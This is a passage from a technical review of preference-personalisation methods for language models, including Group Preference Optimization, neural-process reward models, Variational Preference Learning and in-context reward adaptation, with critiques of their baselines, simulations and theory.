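| GPO | Context examples | A small predictor, once, on other groups' answers |

The researchers used the probabilities that each prompted model gave to the answer letters as its predicted distribution. They tried three ways of describing a group and reported the best. Methods that train on a group's examples received the same number as GPO, 15 with Alpaca and 20 with Llama 2.

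Only in-context fine-tuning closely resembles GPO. It trains on the same groups and learns to predict from examples, but it adjusts the language model itself and gives it the examples as text. The other six methods have no access to the training groups' answers.

### Results for US groups and countries

Averaged over both language models and the three splits, GPO's alignment score was 7.1% higher than the next best method's on the US groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. These percentages understate the difference in one respect, because scores can't go above 1. If GPO scores 0.93 and leads by 7.1%, the next best method scores about 0.87, so GPO is about half as far from the maximum.

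In-context fine-tuning came second on the US groups. On the countries, it came second with Llama 2 and third with Alpaca. It took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO on the same graphics card.

Without training, the language models did badly. Alpaca scored about the same as a uniform guess on the US groups and somewhat better on the countries. Llama 2 scored below a uniform guess on both, which Zhao and colleagues suspect is a side effect of its safety training, since it tended to choose the least harmful-sounding option. Describing the group helped only a little and sometimes produced strange results. Asked how worried Americans without a high-school diploma were about climate change, Llama 2 put 92.3% on "not too worried", which 23.0% of the group had answered.

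Adding a group's example answers to an ordinary prompt lowered a model's scores well below what it achieved with no information about the group. The prompt listed earlier questions with their percentages, then told the model to pick one answer as a member of the group. The researchers suggest that this format was too unlike the models' training text. That is plausible for models from 2023. If it is right, the decline was specific to those models and that prompt rather than a general weakness of giving examples as text.

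### The number of examples

The researchers varied the number of context examples for one country, Nigeria, using Llama 2, to see how the methods improve with more data. GPO's score rose markedly with fewer than ten examples. The few-shot prompt improved too, but it soon levelled off and its results varied more between runs. In-context fine-tuning did better than the few-shot prompt but worse than GPO, and it could use only as many examples as fit in Llama 2's context window. Fine-tuning and reward models trained on Nigeria alone improved slowly.

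The early rise is some of the best evidence that GPO adapts to a group, since a predictor that had only learned average answers would not improve with extra examples. But GPO always received between 10 and 100 context examples during training. Three or four is outside that range, so part of the improvement up to ten may come from reaching it. Results for one country also don't show how quickly GPO adapts to others.

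### Predicting individuals

For the test on individuals, Zhao and colleagues used 15 Pew surveys on different topics, taking 100 people from each survey and 30 answers from each person. They used 12 of each person's answers as context and the other 18 as targets. They trained the predictor on 40% of the people and tested it on the other 60%, counting how often each method predicted a person's answer correctly.

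GPO was the most accurate method across the 15 topics. The comparison was narrower than for groups. Two of the other methods require training a separate model for each person, which would have taken too long for about a thousand people, so the researchers tested them on only one topic, guns. The steered prompt included much more information than in the group tests, with a profile of the person's age, religion, income, region, politics and other details, but it still did worse than GPO.

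The published chart shows the accuracy of random guessing as its reference line. A more demanding reference would be a rule that always predicts the most common answer to each question among people in the training data. If 55% of people choose the same answer to a question about guns, this rule is right 55% of the time without using any information about the individual.

### Effects of the design choices

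Several smaller experiments used Alpaca's embeddings and changed one part of GPO at a time. The table gives the average alignment score for each share of groups used in training.

| Version | Data | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Countries | 0.798 | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| Standard transformer | Countries | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.772 |
| GPO | US groups | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.946 |
| GPO with a description of the group | US groups | 0.900 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
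| GPO with last-token embeddings | US groups | – | – | 0.903 |
| GPO with last-token and averaged embeddings | US groups | – | – | 0.942 |

The caption for the transformer comparison names both survey collections, but the scores are near 0.80, which matches only the country results. The standard transformer scores lower than the Group Preference Optimization version at every split. The gap at 40% is 0.018, which is small given that repeated runs of each version typically differed by 0.007 to 0.009, and it grows to 0.038 at 60%.

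The choice of embedding had a larger effect. Using the last token's embedding instead of the average over all tokens lowered the score by 0.043, a large part of GPO's usual lead over its closest rival. Much of the method's performance therefore depends on how the language model represents a question, which the small predictor cannot change. Joining the two kinds of embedding worked no better than using the average.

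Adding a description of the group lowered the score at all three splits. The drop was 0.010 at 60%, which is smaller than the variation between runs, and 0.020 at 80%. The network had seen at most 18 descriptions, so the experiment does not show that they are useless.

Training on more groups raised the scores on the US data. On the countries, the score rose when 60% of them were used for training but fell back at 80%. The test groups change along with the training groups, so the drop may only mean that the few countries left for testing were harder to predict.

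### The missing group-average baseline

Because the groups answered the same questions, the average of the training groups' answers to each question could serve as a prediction for any new group. The paper does not report this baseline. Such a prediction would need neither a language model nor context examples, so GPO's lead over it would measure what the examples contribute.

An average over training groups should easily beat an untrained language model. Santurkar and colleagues found that every demographic group they examined was closer in its opinions to the US public as a whole than any language model they tested was.

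Zhao and colleagues give the real and predicted answers of six groups to one question about climate change, which has four options from "very worried" to "not at all worried". This allows a rough comparison with a simpler prediction for each group, the average of the other five groups' real answers. The table compares both predictions using the Wasserstein score.

| Group | Really "very worried" | GPO's prediction | Average of the other five | GPO's score | Score of the average |
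|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 45.4% | 44.7% | 55.5% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| No high-school diploma | 39.9% | 37.8% | 56.6% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Hindus | 65.5% | 77.1% | 51.5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Jews | 48.0% | 26.2% | 55.0% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Liberals | 68.6% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Asian Americans | 55.4% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 0.96 | 0.98 |

GPO averages 0.93 and the simple method 0.92, while a uniform guess would get 0.74. So on this question, knowing how other groups answered is enough to achieve nearly all of GPO's improvement over a uniform guess. GPO does adapt to the group, correctly lowering its estimate for people without a diploma and raising it for Hindus. It also lowers its estimate for Jewish respondents, but much too far, to 26.2% when the real share was 48.0%. One question and six groups are too few to show how the methods compare overall, and GPO might lead by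 more across all 500 questions. But the researchers chose this example to illustrate GPO's strengths, so it is unlikely to be one of its worst.

How much this matters depends on whether the test questions also appeared in training. The published algorithm splits each training group's entire set of answers into context and targets, and the paper does not mention holding out any questions. The instructions with the code that Zhao, Dang and Grover released in 2023 cover storing embeddings and training the predictor, but do not mention a split of questions either. Srewa and colleagues, who reused GPO's groups and predictor, describe splitting the groups but not the questions.

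If the test questions did appear in training, the predictor had many chances to learn the usual answer to each. Six of the seven baselines had no such chance, so GPO's lead over them would partly reflect this extra information. Its lead over the seventh, in-context fine-tuning, would be more meaningful, because that method trained on the same groups' answers. But a small network trained repeatedly on the same few thousand items might still memorise the average answers better than a language model does.

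The results would be considerably more impressive if the questions were new. GPO would then have predicted a new group's answers using only the wording of the questions and the group's other answers, with no average answer to rely on. The right simple baseline would also change, perhaps to the average answer to the most similar training question. Developers face this harder task in practice, since a chatbot's replies are almost always new. The similarity scores of Cao and colleagues' language models fell by about a tenth when the questions changed as well as the countries, so good results on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones.

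### Limits of surveys as a test

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Survey samples may not represent a whole group. All the questions were in English, which may distort the results for people who would normally answer in another language. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, whereas later comparisons with GPO as a baseline use people's choices between chatbot replies. A model that matches a group's preferences more closely may also become less helpful or more harmful if the data contains preferences for such responses.

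Durmus and colleagues add that a single distribution per country hides large differences within the country, and that these surveys were not designed to evaluate language models. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating OpinionQA as a benchmark to optimise.

Scoring each question separately also misses how people's answers to different questions are related. According to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), most research on how well language models represent people works this way, and GPO's alignment scores do too. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people support higher taxes and half support more immigration. In one country the same people support both, while in the other nobody supports both. A model that predicts 50% support on each question gets a perfect score for either country, although their politics are quite different.

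## Neural-process reward models: learning from a few choices between two responses

Zhao and colleagues designed GPO for survey answers. In December 2024, Kobalczyk and colleagues released NP-BTL, a counterpart for choices between two responses. It combines a neural process (NP) with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model (BTL), also known as the Bradley–Terry model. NP-BTL uses a few of a person's choices to produce a reward model for that person, without changing its own weights.

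### From a few choices to a personal reward model

NP-BTL has an encoder, which turns the context examples into a list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which scores a response given that list. Write $y_j^w$ for the chosen response in context pair $j$ and $y_j^\ell$ for the rejected one, each together with its prompt. With $N$ context pairs,

$$z = h_2\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} h_1(y_j^w, y_j^\ell)\right), \qquad r(y \mid z) = g(y, z).$$

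Here $h_1$, $h_2$ and $g$ are small neural networks. The network $h_1$ processes one pair at a time, always with the chosen response first, so its output can reflect which response was chosen. The program then averages these outputs, as Garnelo and colleagues' network for curves does. This design, called a Deep Set, accepts any number of pairs in any order.

The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between a person's scores for two responses into a probability, so swapping the responses changes a prediction of 70% to 30%. Each person's scores also put all responses in one consistent order. Ryan and colleagues' adaptation of GPO does not guarantee either property.

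Training follows the same loop as GPO's, but with users instead of groups. Zero to ten of a user's choices serve as context, and twenty serve as targets. The penalty is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid z)$, summed over the targets, and each step adjusts all three networks to reduce it. Training doesn't specify which traits the encoder should record, so the encoder learns to record whatever helps the decoder predict the same user's other choices. Some training steps have no context, and in those the network can do no better than predict as a shared reward model would. This gives it a sensible starting point for a user who has not made any choices yet.

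### One summary for every target

GPO computes separate attention weights over the context examples for each target. NP-BTL computes the summary $z$ without using the target, so every prediction for a user relies on the same $z$.

Suppose that nine of a user's ten choices concern the length of a reply and one concerns religion. If the next comparison is about religion, GPO can give most of the weight to the one relevant example, whereas NP-BTL's average always gives each example a tenth of the weight. NP-BTL can still preserve the choice about religion, because $h_1$ can record it in entries of the list that the other nine examples leave close to zero, and $g$ can then use those entries. But everything that might matter for a later comparison has to fit into 256 numbers. In Nguyen and Grover's experiments with curves, attention removed this bottleneck and improved the predictions on familiar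 data.

However, a fixed summary requires less computation, because the program runs the encoder only once per user and then scores each response with one pass through the decoder.

An average also hides the amount of evidence, since ten copies of one choice have the same average as a single copy. For their experiments on text, Kobalczyk and colleagues replaced the average with a sum. They also added a self-attention layer over the context pairs before the sum, so the summary can reflect how a user's choices relate to one another, but it still does not depend on the target.

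### Variational Preference Learning

Four months earlier, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) had described a closely related method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It also encodes a user's choices and scores responses given the result, but its encoder outputs a probability distribution over $z$ instead of a single value. The encoder gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each entry of $z$, and the program draws $z$ at random from that distribution. Ideally, the distribution is wider when the user's few answers are more ambiguous.

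Training makes the following quantity as large as possible, where $C$ is the context, $q$ the encoder's distribution and $p$ a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1):

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected} \mid z)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises descriptions of a user that differ from the generic one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For one entry of $z$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and 1.44 when $\mu = 1.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The penalty makes the encoder less likely to produce a detailed description of a user from chance patterns in a few choices.

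NP-BTL drops the penalty and the random draw. Neural processes can be built with or without them, and Kobalczyk and colleagues chose to present the simpler version. They describe their model as a generalisation of Variational Preference Learning (VPL) that accepts any number of context pairs instead of a fixed number. The difference seems to lie more in training than in architecture, since VPL's encoder also applies self-attention to a set of pairs and so can process sets of different sizes.

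Poddar and colleagues simulated two kinds of users, those who always prefer the more helpful of two replies and those who always prefer the more honest one, and kept only the pairs on which they disagree. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, VPL chose correctly 74.8% of the time and a shared model 49.8%. They also reversed some of the context choices to imitate careless users. VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter of the choices were reversed, but only matched it when half were, because the context then held no information.

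Training sometimes produces an encoder that gives every user a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The penalty is then zero, and the decoder can still predict many choices from the text alone. This failure is easy to overlook because the result is a shared reward model that looks like a personalised one. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found this "posterior collapse" in VPL at every penalty strength they tried with four types of user. With Llama 3.2 3B, VPL's accuracy was 57.0%, against 57.1% for a shared model.

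With two types, VPL collapsed at the weakest penalty but not at the two stronger ones, so the penalty can't fully explain the collapse. Kim and Kim also blame noisy feedback and decoders that can predict well without $z$. Even when the encoder gave different users different descriptions, these hardly helped the predictions. Accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the shared model. These figures are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues, whose shared model scored about 50% on two types.

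Kim and Kim propose testing for collapse by reversing all of a user's choices, as if the person had the opposite tastes, and running the encoder again. In a working model, the mean changes sign and the variance stays about the same, while in a collapsed model neither changes. They then trained an encoder to respond to reversed choices as a working model should and gave it a more flexible distribution over $z$, which raised accuracy on four types to 61.6%. With only two to four pairs per user, the gain over the shared model shrank to about one point (58.1% against 56.9%).

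*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers during training on two simulated robot-control tasks. VPL was also less accurate on unseen users than the methods the paper proposes.

NP-BTL has no such penalty, but its decoder can still ignore $z$. The decoder learns to use $z$ only if the context helps to predict the targets.

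### NP-DPO: adapting the language model itself

A personal reward model can rank replies, but a chatbot still has to write them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training chatbots on human choices, skips the separate reward model and derives a score from the language model itself:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before training. A reply scores highly if training has made it more likely. Kobalczyk and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so the scores of two replies differ by 1 when their logarithms differ by 20.

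NP-DPO, their extension of this method, makes $\pi$ depend on the user. The encoder computes $z$ as before, and $z$ determines how to scale and shift the output $o_m$ of each attention block $m$ in the language model:

$$o'_m = a_m(z) \cdot o_m + b_m(z).$$

The functions $a_m$ and $b_m$ are linear maps trained together with the language model. Scaling a block's output has the same effect as scaling its last weight matrix, so the context in effect adjusts the model's weights, although the stored weights are the same for every user. Reinforcement learning with GPO's predictor needs a separate training run for each group, but with NP-DPO one model works for all users, and a new user needs only a new $z$.

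Kobalczyk and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, in this way with up to six context pairs per user. With more context pairs, the model's scores for existing replies matched the user's choices more often. The test did not measure whether users would like replies the model writes itself. The researchers call the scaling method a prototype and say it needs larger models and datasets before anyone could rely on it.

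### Tests on simulated users

The main test of NP-BTL on text uses UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and chatbot responses that GPT-4 scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Half of the simulated users always choose the more helpful response and half the more honest one. The predictor receives only the two texts and the choice.

Kobalczyk and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two types disagree, which left 28,763 for training and 3,509 for testing. A shared model averages 50% accuracy on such pairs, however well it has learned the data. With ten examples, NP-BTL came close to two reference models, each trained on the choices of a single type. A version with a third type, users who value truthfulness, gave similar results, although the encoder separated honesty from truthfulness less clearly.

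The filter makes the task easier by guaranteeing that the context contains useful evidence, which real feedback does not always provide. It also makes the task harder by removing all the comparisons that a predictor could get right without knowing the user, so the large gain over the shared model is weak evidence of how large the gain would be on ordinary conversations.

The test pairs were new to the model, but every test user belonged to one of the types in the training data. GPO's survey tests were nearly the opposite, with new groups but questions that had probably appeared in training. Kobalczyk and colleagues partly tested new tastes by simulating users who weigh the qualities in different proportions, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% honesty. Accuracy improved with more examples across the whole range of proportions, but the training users covered the same range.

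### Which choices reveal the user's type

Kobalczyk and colleagues call a pair conflicting if the two types of user would choose differently. Suppose that users never make mistakes and that the predictor knows how helpful and how honest each response is. A single choice from a conflicting pair then reveals the user's type, while a choice from any other pair gives no information about it, because both types would have chosen the same response.

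How often a random pair is conflicting depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two qualities. Let $D_0$ be the difference in helpfulness between the two responses and $D_1$ the difference in honesty. The pair is conflicting when $D_0$ and $D_1$ have opposite signs. If the qualities follow a normal distribution with equal variances, $D_0$ and $D_1$ also have correlation $\rho$.

The probability that both are positive follows from geometry. After rescaling, the possible values of the two differences form a round cloud of points in a plane. $D_0 > 0$ holds on one side of a line through the centre, and $D_1 > 0$ on one side of another. The two regions overlap in a wedge with an angle of $\tfrac{\pi}{2} + \arcsin \rho$. Because the cloud is round, the wedge contains a share of the points equal to its share of the full circle:

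$$P(D_0 > 0,\, D_1 > 0) = \frac{\tfrac{\pi}{2} + \arcsin\rho}{2\pi} = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

Both differences are negative equally often, so the probability that the types agree is twice this. When they agree, the predictor has to guess the user's type and is wrong half the time. The error after one choice is therefore half of the doubled figure, which leads back to

$$\text{error} = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}.$$

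If the more helpful response is always the less honest one ($\rho = -1$), the error is zero. If the two qualities are unrelated, the error is 25%. If they always go together ($\rho = 1$), it is 50%, the same as guessing. Good responses tend to be good in several ways, so positive correlations are the realistic case. At $\rho = 0.7$, only about a quarter of pairs are conflicting and the error is 37%.

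The calculation extends easily to several examples. If a share $c$ of pairs is conflicting and the program draws $m$ of them independently, the probability that none is conflicting is $(1-c)^m$. Only then does the predictor have to guess, so

$$\text{error} = \tfrac12 (1-c)^m.$$

| Share of conflicting pairs | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.05% | below 0.01% |
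| 50% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 21.1% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 29.9% |

Ten random examples are plenty when a quarter of the pairs are conflicting, but far too few when only one in twenty is. The lower rate may be realistic for some differences in values, because few of the response sets that Zhang and colleagues sampled contained a reply expressing traditional values.

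The formula also gives a benchmark for NP-BTL in Kobalczyk and colleagues' simpler simulation, where the options are numbers between 0 and 1. In this simulation $c$ is 50%, and a predictor that mistakes a user's type gets half of the targets wrong. The best possible accuracy is therefore one minus half the error in identifying the type.

| Context examples | NP-BTL | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
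| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 99.98% |

NP-BTL needed ten examples to reach the accuracy that an ideal predictor would have after three. Training ran for at most 50 updates, so longer training might narrow the gap. In a separate simulation with two normally distributed qualities, its error after one choice was close to the theoretical minimum.

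Real users are harder to identify than the formula suggests. If people go against their usual taste a quarter of the time, identifying a user's type from one choice on which the types disagree gives the wrong answer 25% of the time, and a majority vote over three such choices is wrong 16% of the time. A predictor working from text also has to estimate how helpful and honest each response is. With three types of user, one choice between two responses can never separate all of them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that choices alone can mislead a simplified transformer when a person matches no type in the training data.

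A shortage of conflicting pairs also makes the predictor harder to train. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained three versions of NP-BTL on helpfulness and honesty data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of pairs were conflicting, then tested them on conflicting targets. The version trained with 50% conflicting pairs did clearly worse than the other two. All three did worse as the share of conflicting pairs in the context fell.

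A likely reason is that the network learns to use the context only from updates in which both the context and the targets contain conflicting pairs. If the context has none, the network can't infer the user's type from it, and if the targets have none, the network can predict them without knowing the type. Training on datasets of similar, uniformly good responses will therefore tend to produce a predictor that ignores its examples, and collecting more of the same data would fix this only slowly.

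### Choosing which questions to ask

If conflicting pairs are rare, it makes sense to look for them instead of asking at random. The usual rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain. Let $Z$ be what the predictor needs to know, such as the user's type, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gain from question $x$ is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer $a$:

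$$\text{gain}(x) = H(Z) - \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[H(Z \mid x, a)\big].$$

With two equally likely types, the uncertainty about which type a person belongs to is one bit. Their choice on a conflicting pair, where the two types prefer different responses, removes all of that uncertainty, and their choice on any other pair removes none. The question whose answer is hardest to predict isn't always the most informative one. People may pick at random between two almost identical responses, so their choice is hard to predict but gives no information about them.

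VPL's distribution over $z$ makes the gain easy to calculate. On simulated control tasks, such as steering towards the goal a user prefers, Poddar and colleagues needed half as many questions to reach the same performance when they selected questions this way. NP-BTL produces a single value of $z$ with no measure of uncertainty, and Kobalczyk and colleagues leave the active choice of questions to future work.

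Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, do not use a hidden variable. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on sequences of questions and answers from many people, so that it could predict a new person's next answer from the earlier ones. To choose a question, the program simulates the possible answers and calculates how much each would reduce its uncertainty about the answers to the target questions. One test used new respondents from OpinionQA, the survey collection that GPO used. The model could choose from 20 questions and had to predict the answers to five others.

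Choosing questions by expected information gain predicted the answers better than choosing at random. The improvement was about five times larger for unusual opinions, those given by fewer than 30% of respondents. For common opinions, a predictor can rely on what most people think, so a well-chosen question helps less. Wang and colleagues also found that the rule works only with a suitable predictor. In a game of Twenty Questions, it lowered the accuracy of Llama without the special training by almost 15% on the hardest targets, compared with random questions. The survey test used recorded answers, so it doesn't show how people respond to a live interview in which the questions depend on their earlier answers.

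Other systems apply similar rules to different descriptions of a user:

- *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) represents a person as a set of weights on shared reward functions. It next asks about the pair of responses whose predicted outcome varies most, given the remaining uncertainty about the weights.
- *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) shows a new user pairs of screen designs, chosen to reveal which earlier users the person most resembles.
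- *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) allows only five questions and selects them to reduce uncertainty about the user's embedding.

A rule based only on the current task can undervalue the answer to a question. Suppose that asking about a preference requires three units of effort from the user, and knowing it saves one unit per task. The question is not worth asking for one task, but over ten tasks the answer saves ten units. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) proves that a rule based only on the current task never selects such a question, and finds that such preferences are common in its simulated web tasks.

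### Evidence from real people

Poddar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale, so they and Kobalczyk and colleagues relied on simulated users. VPL has since done much worse in tests on real users. In the comparison by Ryan and colleagues, it chose correctly 55% to 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM, roughly as well as GPO. With a margin of error of nearly six points, the Chatbot Arena results are barely distinguishable from guessing, if at all. As with GPO, selecting disputed pairs made the test harder than one using ordinary feedback would be.

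The error formula helps explain why real users tend to require more examples than the simulated ones. Real users do not fall into two types, they sometimes contradict themselves, and their data still includes pairs on which they would all agree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), which represents each person by weights on learned features of a response, refers to adapting to an unknown user with "a few dozen pairs".

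NP-BTL does not seem to have a published test on real people. VPL has become a standard baseline in comparisons on real feedback, including those by Cai and colleagues and in *PerSPL* (2026). *PerSPL* also tests GPO but not NP-BTL.

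## In-Context Reward Adaptation: when choices alone mislead the predictor

A predictor may never learn a new user's real preferences, although more examples should bring it closer. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (May 2026), Zhenyu Sun, Zheng Xu and Ermin Wei proved that a simple transformer can keep predicting the wrong probabilities however many of a person's choices it reads. They proposed also recording how long each choice takes. They concluded that choices alone contain too little information for any transformer, but this does not follow from their proof.

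### A one-layer predictor

In their model, each type of person has a hidden list of numbers $\theta$ that gives how much that type cares about each feature of a response. Let $\phi$ be the features of the second response minus those of the first, and let $z$ be $+1$ if the person chooses the second response and $-1$ otherwise. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the person chooses the second response with probability $\sigma(\phi\cdot\theta)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$.

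The predictor is a single layer of linear attention, which skips the softmax step and uses the products of queries and keys directly as weights. Here the examples' feature differences $\phi_l$ are the keys and the choices $z_l$ are the values. A trained matrix $U$ turns the new pair's feature difference $\phi_q$ into the query. With $N$ examples, the output is

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,(\phi_l \cdot U\phi_q) = \hat{\mu} \cdot U\phi_q, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,\phi_l,$$

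and the predicted probability that the person chooses the second response is $\sigma(s)$.

The product $z_l\phi_l$ equals the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The layer therefore extracts only $\hat{\mu}$, the average of this difference over the examples. Like NP-BTL's summary of a user, $\hat{\mu}$ does not depend on the new pair.

For a pair with difference $\phi$, the average value of $z$ is $\sigma(\phi\cdot\theta) - \sigma(-\phi\cdot\theta) = \tanh(\tfrac12\phi\cdot\theta)$. With unlimited examples, $\hat{\mu}$ therefore approaches

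$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\tanh(\tfrac12\,\phi\cdot\theta)\,\phi\big].$$

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero but flattens as it approaches 1, so doubling a weak preference nearly doubles its contribution to $\mu$, while doubling a strong one barely changes it.

### Why the predicted probabilities stay wrong

The paper's first theorem rules out bad training as the explanation. If people and feature differences vary enough, there is exactly one best $U$, and it approaches a limit at a rate of $1/N$ as the number of examples $N$ grows. The second theorem shows that in some populations, the predictions for some people remain wrong even with unlimited training examples and unlimited examples from those people.

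In effect, the layer estimates $\theta$ by multiplying $\mu(\theta)$ by a fixed matrix. No fixed matrix can recover every $\theta$ this way, because the relation between $\theta$ and $\mu(\theta)$ is nonlinear.

The simplest case has one feature, with differences of $+1$ and $-1$ equally common. Then $\mu(\theta) = \tanh(\theta/2)$, and $U$ is a single number. A decoder that is exact at $\theta = 1$ needs $U = 1/\tanh(0.5) \approx 2.16$.

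| Real $\theta$ | $\mu(\theta)$ | Estimated $\theta$ | Predicted probability | Real probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 2.13 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Since $\mu$ never exceeds 1, this decoder never predicts more than 90%, however firm a person's preference.

Sun and colleagues use the same one-feature case in their proof, with a population that includes every possible $\theta$. The best $U$ for that population is about 2.6, which limits the predictions to 93%. (The published proof halves $\mu$ at one step, which changes the value of $U$ but not the conclusion.) The predictor gets people wrong within the population it trained on, so the theorem is not specific to unfamiliar people.

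The predictor still favours the right response in every row of the table. The theorem concerns probabilities, and a predictor can get every probability wrong without losing any accuracy. The errors become more serious when a pair trades one feature off against another. Suppose the two responses in each example differ by one unit of either brevity or politeness, never both, and a user's weights on these features are $\theta = (5, 1)$. A decoder like the one above estimates the weights as 2.13 and 1. In a new pair, the second response is three units more polite but one unit less brief. Its true advantage is $3 - 5 = -2$, so the user chooses it 12% of the time. The predictor estimates the advantage as $3 - 2.13 = 0.87$ and predicts 70%.

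### What choices reveal about strength

Sun and colleagues describe adaptation from choices as "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data". This would be true if two different people could produce the same $\mu$. But when the feature differences span the whole space, as the first theorem already assumes, no two do. The reason is that $\mu(\theta)$ is the gradient of

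$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[2\log\cosh(\tfrac12\,\phi\cdot\theta)\big],$$

which is strictly convex, and a strictly convex function never has the same gradient at two points.

This can also be checked directly. For two people $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$(\theta - \theta')\cdot\big(\mu(\theta) - \mu(\theta')\big) = \mathbb{E}_\phi\Big[(\phi\cdot\theta - \phi\cdot\theta')\big(\tanh(\tfrac12\phi\cdot\theta) - \tanh(\tfrac12\phi\cdot\theta')\big)\Big].$$

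Because tanh is increasing, the two factors on the right have the same sign. Their product is positive whenever $\phi\cdot\theta$ and $\phi\cdot\theta'$ differ, which happens for some pairs if the features span the space. The average is therefore positive, so $\mu(\theta)$ and $\mu(\theta')$ cannot be equal.

So a nonlinear decoder could recover $\theta$. With one feature, the decoder is $\theta = \ln\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}$, which turns 0.905 back into 3. Sun and colleagues take much of their treatment of response time from *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which includes a theorem to the same effect. Logistic regression fits the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. As the data grows, it recovers $\theta$ from choices alone, up to a constant factor that does not affect the predicted choices.

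Sun and colleagues also write that a choice encodes only the sign of $\phi\cdot\theta$. This is true of people who always make the same choice between the same two options. Doubling such a person's $\theta$ would change none of their choices. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) examines this case with unlimited, error-free comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person's choice can vary when the same comparison is repeated, and how often it varies reveals the strength of their preferences.

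For some kinds of data, even the linear decoder gets most of the answer right. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a standard identity called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mu(\theta) = c(\theta)\,\Sigma\theta, \qquad c(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\phi\big[1/\cosh^2(\tfrac12\phi\cdot\theta)\big].$$

The factor $c(\theta)$ is a positive number that shrinks as preferences get stronger. Any positive multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$ therefore recovers the direction of $\theta$ exactly and gets only its length wrong. Given unlimited examples, the predictor picks the response more likely to be preferred in every pair.

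However, training may not find this decoder. If the training population cares strongly about one feature and weakly about another, the best $U$ for that population corrects more for flattening on the first feature than on the second. It then mispredicts the preferences of a new person with the opposite priorities.

Choices become an inefficient way to measure preferences when the preferences are strong. In the one-feature case, a person with $\theta = 3$ has a 48% chance of choosing their preferred side in all fifteen examples, and a person with $\theta = 5$ has a 90% chance. If that happens, the data can't rule out any larger value of $\theta$. Measuring a $\theta$ of 5 as precisely as a $\theta$ of 1 takes about 30 times as many choices.

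When a dataset pools the choices of anonymous people who each answer once, it can't show how strong their preferences are on average. Suppose half of a pool prefers the second response with strength 5 and the other half prefers the first with strength 1. The second response wins 63% of the time, and the average strength is 2 in its favour. It also wins 63% of the time in a pool where everyone prefers it with strength 0.54, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two pools. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) addresses a related problem, that anonymous choices can't separate indecision from lasting differences of opinion when an interface forces people without a preference to choose. An in-context predictor avoids some of this difficulty because it is given each person's choices as a group, but the problem returns if it treats a country whose members disagree as one person.

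### Transformers with more layers

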